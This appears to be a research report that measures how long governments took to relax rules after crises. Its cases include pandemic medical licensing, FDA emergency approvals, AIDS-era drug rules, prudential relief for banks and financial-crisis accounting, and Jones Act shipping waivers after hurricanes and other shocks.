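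### A licensing rule that mostly stayed in place

Other rules, known as scope-of-practice rules, limit what each profession may do. In many states, a nurse practitioner, who has advanced training and can diagnose patients, needs a doctor's supervision or a formal agreement with one. Physician assistants and pharmacists face similar limits.

Ziemann, Strasser and colleagues, in *State Executive Actions that Changed Healthcare Workforce Flexibility in Response to COVID-19*, read governors' pandemic orders from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They found that 36 states and the District eased licensing for out-of-state practitioners by executive order. Only 17 states loosened scope-of-practice rules for nurse practitioners and other advanced nurses, 18 for physician assistants and 11 for pharmacists. Most of the 28 states that gave advanced nurses less than full authority before the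 pandemic issued no order to expand it.

The comparison holds a lot constant, since the same governors faced the same staff shortage and had much the same emergency powers. Most states loosened one rule, but most states with strict scope-of-practice rules kept them. The count covers only executive orders and misses changes that boards or legislatures made, so the true share of scope-of-practice rules that loosened is probably somewhat higher. Ziemann and colleagues suspect that beliefs about who should practise medicine are deeply embedded in the restrictive states.

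Licence waivers and scope-of-practice rules also differ in what they change. A waiver lets a doctor who has already passed a similar examination in a neighbouring state work somewhere new, while scope-of-practice rules determine who counts as qualified. New Jersey's orders fit this distinction, though one state is weak evidence. It opened a fast route for doctors licensed in other states 16 days after its first case, and a similar one for doctors licensed only abroad after 28 days. The slower rule changes are therefore a better guide than the median of 15.5 days to how soon a government would let unlicensed workers or machines practise medicine.

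### Other countries

Licensing changes outside the United States are harder to date. *Health practitioner regulation and national health goals* (Mahat, Dhillon and colleagues, 2023) reports that many countries adapted their rules for health workers and describes the changes as fundamental to getting staff in place quickly. *Health workforce response to Covid‐19*, a study of Germany, found that all 16 states took measures to expand the workforce. Hamburg and Lower Saxony raised the maximum working day to 12 hours, and two eastern states recruited doctors from Poland. Neither paper gives the dates when these changes began.

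Italy's decree-law of 17 March 2020 let medical graduates practise without the usual state examination and made it easier to employ people with foreign qualifications. The decree came 46 days after the country's first confirmed Covid-19 cases, in two tourists, and 25 days after doctors found the virus spreading near Milan. Australia's regulator opened a temporary register for recently retired practitioners on 6 April, 72 days after the first Australian case.

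In Britain, the doctors' regulator already had the power to register former doctors in an emergency, while the nurses' regulator needed a new statute to do the same for former nurses. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March, and the nurses' temporary register opened on 27 March, 56 days after the first British cases. Former doctors got their registration back the same week. The doctors' regulator could have used its power in February, but the government waited to ask until it was also ready to legislate, so having the power saved almost no time.

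The dates are close to the American median of 58 days from the first national case, which suggests that the American figure depends little on the peculiarities of state government. The countries aren't independent evidence, though, since all of them watched the same hospitals in northern Italy fill up in early March.

Williams, Buchan and Zapata (2022), in *Health workforce governance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that European governments often had to adopt emergency laws to change registration requirements or hire staff through exceptional procedures. Mahat and colleagues note that New Zealand already had a 2003 law that lets health practitioners work outside their normal scope during an emergency without a waiver.

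The 2009 influenza pandemic shows that a long lag may mean only that nobody needed the change sooner. Maryland's governor allowed paramedics to give vaccinations in November 2009, according to *Drawing Parallels Among Past Public Health Crises and COVID-19*. That was about seven months after the first US cases in April, but only about a month after the first vaccine doses became available in October.

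### Eighty-seven policies in 17 countries

Stephens, Berengueres and colleagues (2020) tried to measure pandemic lags systematically in *Does the timing of government COVID-19 policy interventions matter?*. They gathered start dates for 87 kinds of policy in 17 countries between 31 December 2019 and 16 May 2020. They measured each lag in three ways, from the first case in Wuhan, from the first case in the country and from the first death there. They found no clear relationship between how quickly governments acted and their countries' death rates.

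The mean lag was 30.2 days, with a standard deviation of 30.6 days, so the delays varied widely. The starting event matters as much here as it did for the Medicare waiver. For the same set of US policies, the study's figures give an average lag of about 63 days from the Wuhan case, 30 from the first US case and 3 from the first US death.

Countries that the virus reached later tended to act sooner after their own first case. For each day that a country's first case came after Wuhan's, its average lag from first case to action fell by about 0.55 days. The figure would have been zero if governments had responded only to their own cases, and one day if they had all acted on the same calendar dates regardless of where the virus had spread. The result is roughly halfway between, so governments seem to have responded to events abroad as well as at home, much as the American states responded to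 events elsewhere in the country.

Most of the 87 policies were lockdowns, travel bans, loans and other measures that relaxed no rule, so the 30-day average doesn't measure how long relaxations took. Two of the categories are closer to relaxations. Telemedicine measures came an average of 27.2 days after the first national case, and policies to bring in foreign workers or doctors came an average of 40.1 days after it.

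Both averages are unreliable. Two of the 13 telemedicine lags are negative, at −28 and −26 days, which dates those policies to 31 December 2019, the day the study uses as the start of the Wuhan outbreak. These entries probably represent countries that already allowed telemedicine and so do not belong in the average, like the US Army's advertising rule in December 1941. Without them, the mean rises from 27 to 37 days and the median is 39.

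The foreign-worker average is based on seven countries, with lags from 0 to 88 days. Britain has the longest lag, but the study dates its first case to 7 January in one table and 28 February in another. British authorities announced the first cases on 31 January, and counting from that date would cut the lag to 64 days. The study also counts the American lag from 2 February, 12 days after the CDC reported a case.

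Stephens and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the first announcement when they could not find a start date, and that they treated a city's or region's date as the national one when it acted first. Both choices make lags look shorter. They add that a blank in their data can mean either that a country never adopted a policy or that they found no information about it. Researchers therefore cannot treat the blanks as censored cases or use them to estimate the share of countries that never relaxed their rules.

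### Why the large datasets miss relaxations

Researchers built several much larger databases of pandemic policy, but these are little help in measuring how quickly licensing rules changed. *Governments' Responses to COVID-19 (Response2covid19), Global, 2020-2021* (Porcher, 2026) records whether each of 20 measures was in force on each day, for 213 governments. Thirteen concern public health, including school closures, curfews, masks, travel restrictions and public testing. The other seven are economic, such as wage support, tax cuts and lower interest rates. None is a change to a licensing rule. The widely used Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker also focuses on closures, economic support and public health measures.

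These projects were designed to explain how restrictions affected infections and the economy, so they mostly recorded governments adding rules or spending money. Suspending an old rule has no obvious place in an index of how strict a government's response was. Response2covid19 also records policies by country, which is a problem because in the United States a medical board or a state health official may change a licensing rule.

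Ballotpedia (2020), an online encyclopaedia of American politics, listed 2,065 orders that governors and state agencies had issued in response to the pandemic by 29 June 2020. Researchers could use this list to measure how long states took to relax their rules, but they would have to read every order to pick out the relaxations, find when each took effect, and then look for the rules that no order changed.

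The medical boards' own tracker is more useful for studying lags, but each edition shows only the law on that day. In December 2020 it listed 41 states with waivers, 2 that had stopped taking applications and 7 without waivers. Some of those seven may have relaxed their rules in March and restored them by December, so they can't be counted as states that never relaxed them. The May 2023 edition (Federation of State Medical Boards, 2023) listed 47 states with no waiver or a closed one, and a researcher who had only that edition might wrongly conclude that few states had relaxed their licensing rules during the pandemic.

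### Changes that only happened at the same time

Some of the rule changes made in 2020 had nothing to do with the virus. Brookings' *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation* sorts the American changes of that spring into four groups, and this sorting considerably affects any count of how long rules took to loosen.

Some of the rules loosened during the pandemic were already being loosened before it began. The Trump administration had been working for years to weaken fuel-economy standards for cars, and it published the final rule on 30 April 2020. Counting from the first US case would give a lag of 100 days, but the real deadline was political, because a new Congress could easily overturn rules that agencies finished late in the year. The data should exclude changes of this kind.

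Agencies made other changes because staff could not do their normal work. On 26 March the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would not seek civil penalties from firms that missed routine monitoring or reporting because of the pandemic. The pandemic clearly caused this use of enforcement discretion, which came after a lag of 65 days. But the agency was allowing for missing inspectors and closed offices, and had not concluded that the rule was blocking something urgent. Forecasters who want to know how long a government tolerates an obstacle it wants removed should keep such cases separate.

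The third group consists of relaxations meant to fight the disease or help people live with it, such as those for telemedicine and state licensing. It also includes a provision in a coronavirus relief act that removed a legal obstacle to using industrial masks in hospitals. The act became law on 18 March, 57 days after the first US case. Most of the useful evidence on pandemic lags comes from this group.

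Brookings describes attempts to make temporary changes permanent, such as bills in Michigan and Oklahoma to keep takeaway sales of alcohol. Their lag needs to be measured separately, because a permanent law passed in 2021 doesn't lengthen the lag for a rule that a governor had already suspended in March 2020.

The review also includes two censored cases, in which the rules had not changed by the middle of 2020. Federal aviation rules still prevented widespread drone deliveries, although the regulator had let one firm carry medical supplies in North Carolina. The Department of Education had proposed rules to make online university teaching easier but had not finished them.

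### Tests and drugs

Medical approval rules are of a different kind, barring a product from sale until a regulator has judged the evidence. Since 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had standing authority to permit unapproved products, or new uses of approved ones, during a declared emergency. The table gives the dates of the first uses of this authority in the two pandemics since then, and of two changes made during the AIDS epidemic, before the authority existed.

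| Crisis and trigger | What became lawful | Legal effect | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, first US cases reported 21 April 2009 | First test, and new uses of two approved antiviral drugs | 27 April 2009 | 6 |
| Influenza, same trigger | First unapproved drug, peramivir | 23 October 2009 | 185 |
| COVID-19, first US case reported 21 January 2020 | First test, made by the CDC | 4 February 2020 | 14 |
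| COVID-19, same trigger | Laboratories' own tests before FDA authorisation | 29 February 2020 | 39 |
| AIDS, first cases reported 5 June 1981 | Wider access to experimental drugs | 22 June 1987 | 2,208 |
| AIDS, same trigger | Accelerated approval | 11 January 1993 | 4,238 |

The test that the FDA permitted after 14 days came from another federal agency. Private and hospital laboratories had to wait until 29 February for permission to use their own tests before the FDA had finished reviewing them. An old rule stood in their way for less than the full 39 days, because in ordinary times the FDA had rarely enforced its approval requirements against tests that a laboratory made for its own use. Once the government declared an emergency, it expected those laboratories to seek authorisation first. The emergency thus created the barrier, which in practice lasted 25 days, from 4 to 29 February.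 Brookings describes the FDA's obstacles to private testing that month as disastrous in retrospect.

### AIDS and the problem of a slow start

On 5 June 1981 the CDC described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia, the first reported cases of what was later named AIDS. Six years later the FDA issued a general rule that let companies supply promising experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside clinical trials. In December 1992 it published the accelerated approval rule, which took effect the following month. The rule let the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a blood count, that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company had to confirm the benefit in later studies.

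The AIDS lag of 2,208 days is more than 50 times as long as the wait for laboratory COVID-19 tests. Part of the gap comes from starting the count in June 1981, when nobody knew that an epidemic had begun. Doctors had reported only about 270 American cases by the end of that year, whereas COVID-19 passed 1,600 known US infections within eight weeks of the first. Any date between 1982 and 1986 would be defensible as the point when AIDS became a crisis for the government.

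The approval rules also did little harm at first, because there was no drug for them to delay. Scientists did not identify the virus until 1983, and the first patients received the antiviral drug AZT in 1985. In September 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT early because far fewer patients were dying on the drug than on a placebo. The access rule took effect about nine months later. Nine months is therefore a better guide than six years for a forecaster who assumes a useful product already exists.

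Most of the delay came before formal rule-making, while deaths rose and patients organised. The access rule took effect 95 days after the FDA published its final proposal on 19 March 1987, and the accelerated approval rule took effect 271 days after it was proposed on 15 April 1992. Many of the people affected were gay men or drug users, whom politicians had found easy to ignore. By October 1988, when activists who had lost friends to AIDS occupied the street outside the FDA's headquarters, they could argue in detail about how the agency ran its trials.

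Slow-building crises will tend to produce lags of years because historians date them from a first sign that meant little at the time, and because the pressure on the rule builds gradually. No single week forces officials to choose, as mid-March did in 2020. The AIDS changes also rewrote the FDA's regulations permanently, whereas the governors of 2020 could promise that the old rules would come back. A permanent change needs a case that will still convince people after the emergency, and the FDA took more than a decade to make that case for accelerated approval.

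## How long did financial crises take to loosen banking rules?

Banking crises can build as slowly as the AIDS epidemic did, but they are better documented. Bank shares trade every day, central banks publish what they lend, and economists have spent decades recording crises and how governments responded. Four datasets are useful here, but only one mainly covers rule changes, and even that one counts some new restrictions as relief.

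### Rescuing a bank or relaxing its rules

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other debt and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Suppose regulators require capital worth at least 10% of loans, and a bank has $100 in loans and $10 in capital. If the bank loses $2 to defaults, it has $98 in loans and $8 in capital, or about 8.2%. To comply, it must raise new capital or cut its loans to $80. When many banks cut lending at once, healthy businesses lose credit and the slump gets worse.

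The government can support the bank financially by lending to it, guaranteeing its debts or buying its shares, or it can lower the requirement to 8% and let the bank keep operating. Lowering the requirement is an example of *prudential relief*, a temporary easing of the capital, liquidity or accounting rules that banks must meet. Liquidity rules make banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run, and accounting rules determine how large a loss they must report.

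Only prudential relief counts as loosening a rule. The speed of a rescue loan is weak evidence of how long a legal barrier lasts. A central bank usually has the power to lend already, and the delay comes from doubt about whether the borrower is sound.

Most of the research is about rescues. Metrick and Schmelzing's *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (2021) is the largest collection and covers 1,946 government interventions in 143 countries, from a Roman crisis in AD 33 to 2019. Lending is the biggest category, with 561 cases. Changes to rules account for 282, about one in seven, and many of those are bank holidays or moratoriums on debt payments. Relaxed capital and accounting rules have their own label, so a researcher could pick them out and date them. But when a central bank starts accepting riskier collateral, which is also a kind of relaxation, Metrick and Schmelzing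 classify it as lending.

### A hundred relief measures in 2020

The best measurements of prudential relief come from the pandemic. In March 2020 lockdowns threatened to bankrupt borrowers around the world, and regulators eased bank rules so that banks would keep lending. In *Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses*, Brei and Gadanecz (2025) used a policy list kept by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to time 100 such measures taken in 56 countries between January and October 2020.

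The measures fall into two groups. The 35 system-wide measures released capital buffers, which are extra capital that protects the banking system as a whole. The 65 bank-level measures changed the ordinary rules for individual banks, such as minimum capital and liquidity ratios or the treatment of overdue loans. The table gives the average lags in days for all countries, then for countries with and without a coordinating body (a committee that brings the financial authorities together).

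| Countries and start of the clock | System-wide tools | Bank-level tools |
|---|---|---|
| All, from first COVID-19 case | 45 | 55 |
| All, from first government restriction | 56 | 62 |
| With a coordinating body, from first case | 45 | 49 |
| Without one, from first case | 51 | 80 |
| With a coordinating body, from first restriction | 53 | 56 |
| Without one, from first restriction | 66 | 88 |

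The lags from the first restriction are longer because many governments imposed restrictions before they had found a case. Brei and Gadanecz prefer this starting date because countries differed in how promptly they reported cases. It has the usual weakness of a date that governments choose, although the officials who screened airline passengers rarely regulated banks. It is also very early, since it is the first day that the Oxford tracker's index of restrictions rose above zero, which took only a mild measure.

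All of these averages are lower than they would be if every measure had been timed from the trigger, because each later measure is timed from the one before it. If a country eases one rule on day 40 and another on day 60, the data contain lags of 40 and 20 days, which average 30, although the first relief came on day 40. Timing both measures from the trigger would give an average of 50. A long pause between measures can instead make the average longer than the wait for the first relief. A country that acts on day 20 and again on day 200 contributes lags of 20 and 180 days, which average 100. The published figures therefore combine the wait for the first relief with the gaps between later measures, and do not measure either that wait or the typical date of relief.

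The averages also leave out countries that took no measure of a given type. The 56 countries took only 35 system-wide measures, so at least 21 countries released no buffer. Brei and Gadanecz also give averages for first measures only, counting each country that had not acted by 21 October 2020, when their data end, as if it had acted that day. These averages range from 122 to 142 days, depending on the tool and the trigger. They still understate the full wait, because those countries acted later or not at all.

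A euro-area country could appear in the data to have done nothing even though its largest banks already had relief from capital requirements. For the 18 euro-area countries in the sample, the data include only national measures that went beyond those of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the area's largest banks. The ECB eased those banks' capital requirements on 12 March 2020, 48 days after France reported its first COVID-19 cases.

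The bank-level averages have a different problem, because they mix relaxations with bans on paying dividends and on short selling (betting that a share will fall). A dividend ban keeps capital inside a bank and a short-selling ban may slow a panic, but both forbid something that used to be lawful. Every measure in the system-wide group lowered a requirement, so its figure of 45 days from the first case is a clearer measure of how long loosening took, though the restarting clock still affects it.

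Regulators designed these buffers to be easy to release. After the crisis of 2007–09, international standards required banks to build up extra capital in good times so that authorities could free it in a downturn. The 45 days may therefore be a poor guide to rules written without any plan for suspending them. The advantage over bank-level tools was fairly small, though, at 10 days on one clock and 6 on the other. Both groups of lags are also close to the 58-day median for American medical licences, probably because most of the delay for each type of rule came before the general alarm of mid-March.

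Relief for banks came later in countries whose central banks had already cut interest rates or announced asset purchases. Brei and Gadanecz suggest that this earlier support made relief less pressing, much as the power to negotiate urgent contracts had made further changes less pressing during the Korean War.

### Did coordinating bodies make relief faster?

Several agencies may have a say in the same rule, and they can disagree. In a downturn, a supervisor responsible for one bank may want it to hold more capital, while a central bank may worry that all banks will stop lending at the same time. Many countries set up coordinating bodies after 2008 to settle such disputes, and 43 of the 56 countries had one by 2020. Most can only share information or make recommendations. France's High Council for Financial Stability is one of the few that can set a capital buffer itself.

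Bank-level relief came about 20 days sooner in countries with a coordinating body, after allowing for region, income, population density, hospital capacity and the strength of the government's pandemic response. The standard error is about 12 days, so the true effect could be close to zero. The evidence on system-wide tools is mixed. In countries with a coordinating body, the first release came about 15 days later, but releases overall came about 3 days sooner on average.

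Brei and Gadanecz also fitted a survival model, which properly accounts for the censored cases. They estimate that a country with a coordinating body had a 44% chance of easing a bank-level rule within 100 days, against 27% without one. The waiting time restarts after each measure in this model too, so a country that eased its rules in March and then took no further measure would enter the data once as a success and again as a long wait without easing. The 44% is therefore not the chance of a first relaxation, which was probably higher.

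The gap between 44% and 27% also looks too wide to be the effect of the coordinating body alone. In the same model, having such a body multiplies the hazard by about 1.43, which would raise a 27% chance over 100 days to about 36%. Other differences between the two groups of countries may explain the rest of the gap.

The committees themselves may not have saved much time, for several further reasons. Only 13 countries lacked a committee, and they contributed just 12 of the bank-level measures. In most of those countries the central bank ran prudential policy, so they may have had less need for a committee. If committees worked by forcing agencies to act, those with stronger powers should have been faster. But in the linear estimates for first bank-level measures, committees that could only advise and share information were associated with relief about 32 days sooner, compared with about 12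 days for more powerful committees. Better-prepared governments may also have been more likely to set up a committee. Having a committee made no clear difference to whether a country eased its rules at all.

### How long governments waited to rescue banks

The pandemic was an unusual banking crisis because the shock came from outside the banks and regulators could see it coming. *Dealing with bank distress* (Adler and Boissay, 2020) covers ordinary episodes, in which banks got into trouble and officials had to work out how serious it was. It matches more than 300 interventions in 29 countries between 1980 and 2016 to 62 episodes of bank distress.

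The measurement starts in the quarter when bank shares begin to fall. The underlying list of episodes is based on drops of more than 30% in a year, together with widespread bank failures. Officials cannot choose this date, as they can with an emergency declaration. But the date can only be identified in hindsight, because in the first weeks of a fall in bank shares nobody knows whether it will end in a crisis or a recovery. Adler and Boissay open with a remark by Timothy Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, about the "inevitable fog of diagnosis" at the start of any crisis.

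Governments introduced no new tool in the first year in 45% of the episodes, and more than eight in another 12%. When governments did intervene, most of the interventions came in the first year, so the record seems to divide between governments that acted fairly soon and those that did little for a long time. The data are quarterly, so they cannot distinguish a response in five days from one in two months.

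The 45% covers rescue lending, guarantees, asset purchases and "bad banks", which take over doubtful loans. It leaves out lower capital requirements and looser accounting rules, so it cannot be used as a point on a survival curve showing the share of banking rules still in force. The tool closest to a relaxed rule is a central bank's decision to accept a wider range of collateral, which is the most common form of lending support in the data.

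Not every case in the 45% represents a slow government, either. The list has about 50% more episodes than the best-known crisis database has for the same countries, and many of its episodes never became full crises. In some of those, officials may have done nothing because the banks recovered without help.

### Crises that officially begin when the government acts

That better-known database is Laeven and Valencia's *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2026), whose latest edition lists 164 crises between 1970 and 2025. Its start dates are a poor basis for measuring lags, because its definition of a crisis includes the government's response.

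An event normally has to meet two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, and the government must have intervened significantly, which usually means using at least three of these six measures:

- deposit freezes or bank holidays
- major nationalisations
- restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP
- central bank support worth at least 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities
- major guarantees
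- asset purchases of at least 5% of GDP

The database dates the start of a crisis to the first year that meets both conditions. If a country's banks begin to fail in one year and the government does nothing substantial until the next, the database will generally date the start to the second year, and the measured delay will be close to zero. Adler and Boissay make the same objection to lists that date crises by the policies that followed them.

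Very large losses are enough on their own for a crisis to qualify, for example if more than 20% of loans have gone bad. This exception includes some crises that governments neglected. But two of the other ways to qualify, closures of banks with at least 20% of the system's assets and restructuring costs above 5% of GDP, usually involve government action.

The definition also excludes some of the fastest responses. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Within days, the US government protected all the bank's depositors and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility. Laeven and Valencia leave the episode out, partly because early intervention stopped the runs from spreading. They also leave out the failure of Credit Suisse that month, where central bank support reached 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities,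 just under their 5% threshold.

The database can therefore omit cases where a government acted quickly and succeeded, as well as moderate distress that a government ignored. Omitting the first makes governments look slower, while omitting the second makes them look more active, and we have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The database is still useful for studying what crises cost and how governments resolve them, since those questions don't depend on how long governments waited before a crisis's official start.

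An earlier edition, Laeven and Valencia's *Resolution of Banking Crises* (2012), measured a lag that does not depend on a crisis's start date. It counted the months from when central bank lending became extensive to when the government began a broad programme to put capital into banks. The median was 12 months in earlier crises and zero in those of 2007–09. Both events are rescue measures, so this lag also doesn't measure how long rules took to loosen. But public money for banks generally needs legislation, which most governments used to put off for about a year, so the drop does show how much a political delay can shrink.

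Metrick and Schmelzing search for interventions first, so that they can include cases where the government may have prevented a crisis. They began with 456 crises that appear in at least one of four major lists, including an earlier edition of Laeven and Valencia's, and found 1,178 interventions in them. They found another 768 interventions outside those crises and grouped them into 455 "candidate crises". Some of these may be crises that earlier researchers overlooked, and others may be cases where the government acted early enough to prevent one. Economic losses were smaller on average after the candidate crises, which fits either explanation.

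Metrick and Schmelzing normally identify candidate crises by finding interventions, so their collection has few cases in which banks struggled and the government did nothing. They do mark crises for which they found no intervention or found that officials had deliberately refused to act, which most datasets don't do. Their end dates are less suitable for measuring lags, because for several types of intervention they accept a published plan or a statement of intent, which can come well before a legal change.

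So none of the three historical datasets shows how long after a crisis a banking rule was loosened. For crises before 2020, it is more reliable to trace when particular rules changed.

### The United States in 1933

By early 1933 thousands of American banks had failed and depositors were withdrawing cash and gold. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state, and the panic spread as people elsewhere feared their own state would be next. President Hoover, with only weeks left in office, would not close the nation's banks without the agreement of President-elect Franklin Roosevelt, who did not want to share responsibility before he took power.

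Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed all the country's banks on 6 March, relying on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies. Using that law in peacetime was legally doubtful. The bank holiday freed banks from their duty to repay depositors on demand, but it also prevented depositors from using their money. It is therefore better described as a restriction that gave the government time to change other rules than as a relaxation.

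The Emergency Banking Act made those changes on 9 March, the same day Congress received it, passed it and sent it to the president. The act approved the bank holiday after the fact. It let the Federal Reserve issue a type of currency not backed by gold, and it let nationally chartered banks raise capital by selling preferred shares, which the government could buy. The first banks reopened on 13 March.

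The Emergency Banking Act of 1933 came 23 days after Michigan closed its banks and five days after Roosevelt took office. The five days roughly show how fast a determined government could legislate, although officials of the outgoing administration had already worked on the plans and stayed to help. The other 18 days were mostly a delay in deciding what to do, caused by the transfer of power, which at the time took four months.

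Treating Michigan as the trigger also leaves out an earlier relaxation. The Bank of United States, a large New York bank, had closed on 11 December 1930 during the first wave of panics. The Federal Reserve then had to back its notes with gold worth at least 40% of their value and cover the rest with more gold or short-term commercial loans. On 27 February 1932, 443 days after the New York failure, Congress let it use government bonds in place of those loans. Like the contracting act of December 1941, the 1933 act loosened a rule that Congress had already started to loosen.

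### From Lehman's failure to looser accounting, 2008–09

Fair-value accounting requires banks to record certain assets at the price they would currently sell for. In 2008 hardly anyone was buying securities backed by American mortgages, so the few prices were very low. Banks that used these prices had to report large losses, which reduced their capital and could push them below the legal minimum. The banks argued that the prices reflected panic rather than what borrowers would eventually repay. Many investors replied that the banks wanted to hide real losses.

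The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Four days later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short selling of financial shares. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue law on 3 October, 18 days after the failure, but accounting rules took longer to change.

The first step clarified the existing rule without changing it. On 30 September, staff of the SEC and of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, explained that banks could use their own estimates when no active market existed. The rescue law then confirmed that the SEC could suspend fair-value accounting, but the SEC did not do so, and in December it advised Congress against a suspension.

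Pressure grew as bank shares kept falling. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the head of the standards board to change the rule quickly or Congress would. The board voted for the change on 2 April and published it on 9 April. The new guidance gave banks more room to disregard prices from distressed sales, and a companion change kept some losses out of their reported profits. Banks could apply both to their accounts for the quarter that had ended on 31 March.

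The board published the guidance 206 days after Lehman failed and 28 days after the hearing. Those 28 days are the better estimate of how long the board needed once it had little choice. The earlier 178-day delay was partly deliberate, because accounting boards have some independence so that they can resist companies that dislike their own results.

The international board, whose rules apply to listed companies in the European Union, loosened its rule much sooner, after European governments threatened to change it themselves. On 13 October 2008, 28 days after Lehman's failure, the board skipped its normal public consultation and let banks move some assets out of the fair-value category. The European Commission adopted the change two days later. Banks could backdate the move to 1 July, 76 days before Lehman failed, but as with the Medicare waiver, backdating could not change what anyone had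 already done.

Lehman's failure is also a late starting date for measuring how long a rule about valuing mortgage securities took to loosen. The French bank BNP Paribas had already frozen three investment funds on 9 August 2007 because it could no longer price some of their American mortgage assets. The next table gives the lags for both crises from each starting date.

| Clock starts | Rule change | Lag in days |
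|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1930: Bank of United States closes | Government bonds can back the currency, 27 February 1932 | 443 |
| 11 December 1930: same event | Emergency Banking Act, 9 March 1933 | 819 |
| 14 February 1933: Michigan closes its banks | Emergency Banking Act | 23 |
| 4 March 1933: Roosevelt takes office | Emergency Banking Act | 5 |
| 9 August 2007: BNP Paribas freezes funds | International accounting change, 13 October 2008 | 431 |
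| 9 August 2007: same event | US accounting guidance, 9 April 2009 | 609 |
| 15 September 2008: Lehman fails | International accounting change | 28 |
| 15 September 2008: same event | US accounting guidance | 206 |

The dates of published rules may still overstate how long banks had to wait. Laeven and Valencia remark in a footnote that supervisors had temporarily let many banks avoid recognising market losses, which made their capital look larger than it was. Such tolerance works like unannounced enforcement discretion. Supervisors have good reason to keep it quiet, because news that a bank needs leniency could start a run. The quickest relaxations in a banking crisis may therefore be impossible to date.

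## How long did energy and supply shocks take to suspend shipping and permitting rules?

Waivers of American shipping law are much easier to date than a bank supervisor's quiet leniency, because a cabinet secretary usually signs them. The same government has also waived the same rule in many different emergencies, so differences in how long the waivers took must come from something other than the rule.

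The Jones Act, a section of a 1920 shipping law, requires cargo shipped between two American ports to travel on American-built, American-owned ships that fly the American flag and have mostly American crews. In 2018, only 57 ocean-going tankers qualified. When a storm shuts a pipeline, the only tanker available to carry fuel up the coast may be foreign, and the Act forbids it from making the trip.

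### A waiver power left over from war

The Jones Act has no waiver clause of its own. Papavizas and Shapiro (2018), in *Jones Act Administrative Waivers*, trace the waiver power to an order President Roosevelt signed on 12 December 1941, five days after Pearl Harbor. The order let the commerce secretary waive shipping laws for the war, and Congress put the power into a statute the following March. The earliest Jones Act waiver they found is dated 31 March 1942, 114 days after the attack.

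The power lapsed after the war. Early in the Korean War, on 9 August 1950, the Navy asked for it back, and Congress restored it on 27 December, 185 days after the North Korean invasion. This time Congress set no expiry date, so later governments have needed only a decision and a signature to use it.

The statute allows a waiver only in the interest of "national defense". Customs officials have said they cannot consider safety or commercial convenience. But under agreements federal agencies made in 1987 and 1990, a serious energy shortage can count as a defence matter, which is how a wartime power came to be used after hurricanes.

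The Department of Homeland Security must grant a Jones Act waiver if the defence secretary requests one. For any other request, the Maritime Administration, which promotes American shipping, must first find that too few American ships are available. Defence requests avoided that check until 2021. *Colonial Pipeline What It Takes to Waive the Jones Act*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that Congress then extended the ship-availability conditions to defence requests.

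### Eight shocks, seven waivers

The table shows the time from the day a storm came ashore, a pipeline closed or a war began to the day the department issued its first waiver.

| Shock and trigger | Waiver issued | Lag in days | What the waiver covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 1 September 2005 | 3 | Petroleum and its products |
| Hurricane Rita, 24 September 2005 | 26 September 2005 | 2 | Petroleum and its products |
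| Hurricane Sandy, 29 October 2012 | 2 November 2012 | 4 | Petroleum products going to the Northeast |
| Hurricane Harvey, 25 August 2017 | 8 September 2017 | 14 | Refined petroleum on listed routes |
| Hurricane Irma, reached Florida 10 September 2017 | 8 September 2017 | −2 | Same waiver as Harvey |
| Hurricane Maria, reached Puerto Rico 20 September 2017 | 28 September 2017 | 8 | All goods going to Puerto Rico |
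| Colonial Pipeline shutdown, 7 May 2021 | 12 May 2021 | 5 | One company's fuel shipments |
| Attack on Iran, 28 February 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 17 | 659 categories of goods, nationwide |

If the waiver for Harvey and Irma is counted once, from Harvey's arrival, the seven lags range from 2 to 17 days, with a median of 5. Papavizas and Shapiro date Harvey's arrival to 27 August, two days after it first came ashore in Texas. Using their date would make that lag 12 days and leave the median unchanged.

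JD Supra's *Jones Act Waiver Granted in Response to Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* attributes the waiver to fuel losses from both storms, but the department issued it two days before Irma reached Florida. Irma's lag is therefore negative, in the way Friedman had in mind.

The Katrina waiver shows that official records can make a response look slower than it was. *Regulatory Waivers and Extensions Pursuant to Hurricane Katrina* (Copeland, 2005), a list that the Congressional Research Service compiled for Congress, dates the waiver to 7 September, when the government's official journal printed it. The notice itself, the Department of Homeland Security's *Waiver of Compliance With Navigation and Inspection Laws* (2005), is dated 1 September. A dataset built from publication dates would record a delay of 9 days instead of 3.

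The owner of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast, shut it down on a Friday after a ransomware attack. The Department of Homeland Security approved the first Jones Act waiver late the next Wednesday, five days later, as the pipeline was restarting (Axios, *Biden admin grants Jones Act waiver to ease fuel shortages*, 2021). A second company received a waiver on Thursday (Schuler, *DHS Approves Second Jones Act Waiver*, 2021). Each waiver covered only one company, so this was a narrower relaxation than the one that came three days after Katrina.

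Procedure does not explain why some waivers were slow. After Sandy, the Maritime Administration canvassed shipping executives before the department acted, yet the waiver took only four days. In 2017 the government used the defence route, which then required no such check, and took 14 days for Harvey and 8 for Maria. One company asked for a general waiver on 2 September, eight days after Harvey came ashore, and the government took six more days to grant a shorter one. After Maria, the administration first said no waiver was necessary, and President Trump said many people in the shipping industry didn't want the law lifted.

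The median lag of five days also leaves out cases in which the government issued no waiver. Papavizas and Shapiro found no general waiver after any hurricane before Katrina, although the power had existed since 1950. In September 2005, farm groups asked for a waiver covering agricultural goods for the rest of the year. The agriculture secretary said there were enough American ships, and the government never issued the waiver.

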